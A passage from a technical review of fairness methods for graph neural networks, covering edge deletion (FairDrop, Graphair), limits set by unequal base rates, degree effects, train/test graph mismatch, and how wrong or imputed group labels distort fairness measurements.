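| Graphair | 9.26 | 5.17 | 1.00 | 4.13 | 2.39 |
| FairSIN | 11.07 | 7.36 | 0.83 | 6.55 | 1.59 |

All three methods lowered ΔSP on Credit Defaulter and Income. The reduction was 8 to 11 points on Income, where the GCN had the largest gap. None clearly improved on the GCN on NBA or Pokec-n, where Graphair and FairSIN had done well in their original papers. Graphair was 2 to 12 points more accurate than the GCN on all five datasets. Lu and colleagues give standard deviations only for their own method, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences are real.

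## When changing the graph costs accuracy

The same method can lower predictive performance by several points on one graph and by almost nothing on another. With GCN, for example, NIFTY lowered AUROC by five points on Recidivism and by one on Credit Defaulter. Some loss is unavoidable if the groups' true rates differ and the goal is a ΔSP of zero. The rest depends on what information the altered edges carried, how many neighbours people have, which graph the model uses for its predictions, and whether the group data is correct.

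### Unequal base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose 60% of the men in a bank's data are good risks and a model approves 50% of the men. Even if every man it approves is a good risk, it still rejects good risks who make up 10% of the men. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions.

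If ΔSP is zero, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, p. With base rates a and b, the two error rates therefore satisfy

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |a − p| + |b − p| ≥ |a − b|.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this limit for every classifier, regardless of any transformation applied to the data first, so it also holds for altered graphs.

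With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2. The model could approve half of each group and get 10% of each wrong. It could also approve 60% of each group, with no errors in the first and 20% in the second. If the groups are the same size, accuracy is at most 90% either way. If the first group makes up 80% of the data, the second option is 96% accurate, but all the errors are in the smaller group.

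By the same argument, even a partial reduction in ΔSP puts a lower limit on error. If a model has a ΔSP of ε, its error rates add up to at least |a − b| − ε, which is 0.15 in this example when ε is 0.05.

The limit applies to total error, so it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. On Pokec-n, the base rates differ by only about three points between regions, while the models typically misclassify around 30% of users. The two regions' error rates add up to about 0.6, far above the minimum of 0.03, so unequal base rates can't explain why a method loses accuracy there. On Qian and colleagues' Sport graph, the base rates differ by 86 points, which would force a large loss of accuracy.

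ΔEO has no such limit, because it is zero for a perfect classifier whatever the base rates. A perfect classifier also satisfies equalized odds and accuracy parity (equal error rates in both groups), and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes this for accuracy parity. Reducing ΔEO to zero can still lower an imperfect model's accuracy. For example, if a model recognizes 90% of creditworthy men but only 70% of creditworthy women, because the women's records are less informative, it may be able to close the gap only by rejecting more creditworthy men.

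### Edges that carry both group and label

Deleting within-group edges costs accuracy if those edges also help predict the label. Suppose the task is to predict people's field of work, and each person has ten neighbours, eight of them from the same region. In one network, most people's colleagues live nearby. In another, nearby friends are mainly relatives and school friends, and the contacts in the other region are colleagues. Deleting six of the eight same-region neighbours at random leaves two from each region, so averaging no longer separates the regions in either network. The effect on the label, measured by the factor (1 − 2q)√d, is very different:

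| Network | Same field, within region | Same field, between regions | Label factor before | Label factor after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleagues nearby | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1.90 | 0.75 |
| Colleagues elsewhere | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Deleting the edges removes more than half of the label signal in the first network but strengthens it in the second, where those edges carried no information about the label.

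Whether this happens depends on the edges' scores, where an edge scores +1 if its two nodes share a label and −1 if they don't. The factor is a node's total score divided by √d. Deleting a few edges raises the factor only if their average score is less than half the average for all edges. For larger deletions, the threshold moves up towards the full average. Within-group edges average 0.75 in the first network, where all edges average 0.6, and 0 in the second, where all edges average 0.2. A user can estimate both averages from the training labels before deleting anything.

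Overall label homophily isn't enough for this check, and its value for Pokec-n is uncertain. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues measured 0.59 on a smaller sample, but *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.75 for the full network. With the higher figure, the label factor would be 0.5√d instead of 0.18√d, so random deletions would remove almost three times as much label signal.

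Changing edges to improve accuracy can also reduce fairness. Standard rewiring methods try to prevent over-smoothing, where repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike, and over-squashing, where a node has to compress information from too many distant nodes. Wang, Fesser and Weber (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring*, found that these methods reinforce existing group divisions and improve accuracy while reducing fairness. They propose adding a fairness constraint to the rewiring.

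### When aggregation adds little bias

If aggregation doesn't make the groups easier to tell apart, deleting edges risks accuracy for little benefit. Jiang and colleagues' condition for aggregation to increase bias corresponds to (1 − 2q)²d > 1. They tested it on random graphs by measuring how much one round of aggregation changed ΔSP. Their standard graphs had 10,000 nodes with about ten neighbours each. With two equally large groups, the condition then requires a sensitive homophily above about 66%.

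In these tests, bias generally increased more when homophily was higher, the graph was denser or larger, or the groups were closer in size. The effect of graph size may not apply to real social networks. Jiang and colleagues kept the share of possible edges constant, so nodes in larger graphs had more neighbours, but people don't have ten times as many friends when a social network has ten times as many users. If d stays the same, the formula predicts almost no effect of size.

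Group balance matters because unequal groups have more within-group links by chance. If one group has 90% of the nodes, random linking alone gives a homophily of 0.82, but if the two groups are equally large, the same value means that nodes link within their own group far more often than chance would produce.

Their tests on real graphs also show how much accuracy the edges provided:

| Dataset | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP ΔSP | GCN ΔSP |
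| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pokec-z | 70.48 | 71.78 | 1.61 | 3.25 |
| Pokec-n | 72.48 | 73.09 | 1.53 | 3.48 |
| NBA | 65.56 | 61.90 | 22.37 | 23.70 |

On the Pokec graphs, using the edges raised accuracy by about one point and doubled ΔSP. On NBA, using the edges lowered accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to low label homophily. That result suggests that deleting edges from NBA would not lower accuracy, but Qian and colleagues later found that a GCN had a clearly higher AUROC than an MLP on the same graph. Neither result is reliable because the test set has only about 100 players.

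Loveland and colleagues looked at individual neighbourhoods instead of whole graphs. They compared GNNs that blend a node's own features with its neighbours' (GCN, GAT and SGC) with four designs that help keep the two separate, including GraphSAGE. On Pokec-n, the first type had an average accuracy of 66% and a ΔSP of 6 points, while the second had an average accuracy of 69% and a ΔSP of 1 point. The two types began to differ in fairness among users whose neighbours were mostly from their own region but who shared a label with fewer than 40% of those neighbours. These users resemble the people in the second invented network, whose within-group links reveal their region but give little information about their work.

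Changing the backbone may therefore improve both fairness and accuracy without changing the edges, but not reliably. On NBA, the second type of backbone was nine points more accurate and had a lower ΔSP, but its ΔEO was higher, at 11 points compared with 6. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, plain GraphSAGE had a lower ΔSP than plain GCN on German Credit and Recidivism but a higher ΔSP on Credit Defaulter.

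### Who loses when edges disappear

Average accuracy can hide a loss among people with few links. FairDrop with δ = 0.25 removes each within-group edge with a probability of 75%. For people whose neighbours all belong to their own group, the chance of losing every neighbour in a given copy of the graph is:

| Neighbours | Random dropout of half the edges | FairDrop, δ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
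| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 13% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

The GNN can then use only the person's own features. A single between-group neighbour makes this much less likely. Someone with three neighbours from their own group and one from the other loses all four in only about 11% of copies.

Nodes with few links are already harder to classify. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (Hoang, Jeon and Lee, 2025) shows this for a graph transformer on two networks of Amazon products, and warns that random edge dropout can severely degrade the representations of such nodes. Its method, DegFairGT, instead adds edges, favouring pairs of nodes that both have few neighbours, are within a few steps of each other and belong to the same cluster of similar features. The weight for a pair is 1/√(d_i · d_j),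 where d_i and d_j are the nodes' numbers of neighbours, so two nodes with two neighbours each get ten times the weight of two nodes with 20 each.

This remedy could conflict with group fairness. If the features reveal group membership, the clusters will partly match the groups, and many new edges will connect nodes in the same group. Choosing new neighbours from the other group would avoid this, but on Pokec-z, FairAug added edges only to users who already had a between-group link.

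The losses can also differ between groups. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200, with an average of ten neighbours per person in each. Every between-group edge has one end in each group, so people in the smaller group have four times as many of these edges on average, for example 2 rather than 0.5. FairDrop would leave them with an average of 3.5 neighbours and people in the larger group with 2.75. The larger group loses more information in this example, which could narrow an accuracy gap between the groups or open a new one.

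### Training on one graph and predicting on another

Graphair trains on altered views of the graph but predicts from the original, which still contains the group signal that was weakened during training. The same is true of a model trained with FairDrop, unless the test graph is also altered.

In the earlier example, people have 20 neighbours from their own group and one from the other, and the groups' means on a feature differ by half a standard deviation. A model that gives a positive prediction to everyone whose neighbourhood average is above the midpoint between the groups would have a ΔSP of about 70 points on the original graph. On FairDrop's copies, where people have an average of 5.75 neighbours left, the same model with the same cut-off would have a ΔSP of about 34 points. Measuring fairness on the altered copies would therefore miss about half of the gap.

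The mismatch can also affect accuracy, because a model trained on sparse copies may rely too little on neighbours when the full graph is available. GIN sums over neighbours, so its sums would also be 3.7 times as large on the original graph as in training, unless the remaining edges get a higher weight during training.

Random edge dropout is meant to make a GNN less dependent on particular edges. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, found that it has limited benefit for supervised learning and traced this to the design of many GNNs. They add a block of parameters to make the model more robust, and report consistent improvements, including for nodes with few neighbours.

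A similar mismatch arises when test nodes have different neighbourhoods from training nodes. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, analysed a simple GNN trained on data in which group and label always coincide. They compared two test nodes that have the same label but belong to different groups. The gap between the nodes' predicted scores is proportional to

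[1 + d(2h′ − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)],

where h is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label in the whole graph, and h′ is that share among the test nodes' own edges. With d = 10 and h = 0.8, the ratio is 1 when h′ is also 0.8. It rises to 1.57 when h′ is 1, falls to 0.14 when h′ is 0.5, and reaches −0.71 when h′ is 0.2.

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the gap grows as h′ moves away from h in either direction, but their formula supports this only when h′ rises above h. As h′ falls below h, the gap first shrinks, disappears at about h′ = 0.45 in this example, and then grows in favour of the other group. In their experiments, fairness worsened by up to 24% on real graphs and 30% on partly synthetic ones. This happened when there was a large mismatch between training and test nodes, and the test nodes had mostly different-label neighbours in a graph where most edges join nodes with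 the same label. They did not test fair augmentation, but deleting many within-group edges only during training can create such a mismatch.

Methods that also predict on the changed graph, such as EDITS and FASD, avoid predicting on data unlike what the model was trained on. But when a new client arrives, someone has to repair that client's links too, or the mismatch returns. With FairDrop, one could average the predictions for a person over many altered copies of the graph, but this requires running the model many times.

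### Wrong group data

Nearly every method covered so far needs to know which group each person belongs to. Suppose each person's recorded s is wrong independently with probability 10%. An edge is mislabeled as within-group or between-group when exactly one of its two nodes has the wrong value, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. FairDrop with δ = 0.25 then keeps 66% of the true between-group edges instead of 75%, and 34% of the true within-group edges instead of 25%. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 50 to 32 percentage points.

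The last column below shows how this affects a graph with 20 within-group edges for every between-group edge. Before any deletion, 4.8% of that graph's edges are between groups.

| People with wrong s | Edges of the wrong type | Difference in keep rates | Between-group share after FairDrop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 13.0% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.32 | 8.8% |
| 20% | 32% | 0.18 | 6.7% |
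| 30% | 42% | 0.08 | 5.5% |

At an error rate of 30%, FairDrop is little better than random dropout. It still deletes more than half of the edges, so most of the potential loss of accuracy remains even though most of the rebalancing is gone.

Errors from imputation, which estimates missing values, can be worse because they aren't random. A common approach assigns each person to the group that most of their neighbours belong to. A woman with nine male neighbours and one female neighbour would then be labelled a man. Her nine edges to men would look like within-group edges, and FairDrop would delete most of them, even though it is meant to keep edges between groups.

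### How imputation can hide bias

Errors in recorded group membership also distort fairness measurements. If two groups were the same size and 10% of records, chosen at random, listed the wrong group, a true ΔSP of 40 points would be measured as 32.

Errors in recorded gender can hide the gap completely if they are related to the model's predictions. In the invented example of ten bank clients, the model approves four of the five men and two of the five women. Suppose the bank doesn't know the gender of client H, a woman the model rejected, and records her as a man. The approval rates become four in six for men and two in four for women, and ΔSP falls from 40 to 17 points. If the bank also records client C, an approved man, as a woman, both rates become 60% and ΔSP falls to zero, even though the model's decisions are unchanged.

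*Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023; ICLR 2026) gives a similar example. ΔSP is 25 points among the clients whose gender is known. Filling in each missing gender with the majority gender among the client's neighbours lowers it to 9 points, while the least favourable way of filling them in raises it to 47.

They then ask what someone could achieve by choosing which values of s to withhold, without falsifying any. Finding the best choice is computationally intractable even in a simplified version of the problem, but hiding s for the nodes with the fewest neighbours works well, because these values are the hardest to impute with a GNN. When less than half of the values were known, imputation with a GCN consistently underestimated the true bias in the labels. This can happen without an attacker, because people with few contacts may also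 be the ones who leave their profiles incomplete.

Lina and Silva's own method, BFtS, trains a classifier to be fair under worst-case assumptions about the missing values. One network fills in those values to make fairness as hard as possible to achieve, a second is trained to predict group membership from the classifier's representations, and the classifier is trained to be fair despite both. In their tests, BFtS rarely underestimated bias and often had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the alternatives. It could still reduce accuracy if the filled-in values make the gap between groups look much larger than it is.

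Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced FGLISA in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* for cases where only some people's s is known. They point out that the known values may not be representative. For example, men in a male-dominated field such as software engineering may be more willing to state their gender. They also warn that a model trained to infer groups and make fair predictions at the same time can reduce its measured bias by moving people between groups, as the bank did with clients C and H. FGLISA is designed to separate information related to s from everything else before inferring the missing values. Its causal model assumes that s has no direct effect on the true label, which would be wrong if the labels record discriminatory decisions.

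A lender may have no group data. *Fair GNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites US rules that require creditors to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, religion or sex. The method infers s from the features and links, then tries to remove the group information from each representation while keeping what is useful for the task. This is meant to avoid losing accuracy by deleting everything related to s.

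Fair GNN-WOD penalizes any dependence between the labels and the inferred groups, to prevent the labels from influencing the groups. But if the real groups' base rates differ, s and the label are dependent, and the penalty pushes the inferred groups towards equal base rates. A model could then appear fair for the inferred groups and still have a large ΔSP for the real ones. BFtS errs in the opposite direction by searching for the group assignment that maximizes bias.

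Checking the fairness of any method requires some reliable group data. Fairwos, by Wang and colleagues, trains without the sensitive attribute s but still needs it at test time to measure ΔSP and ΔEO.
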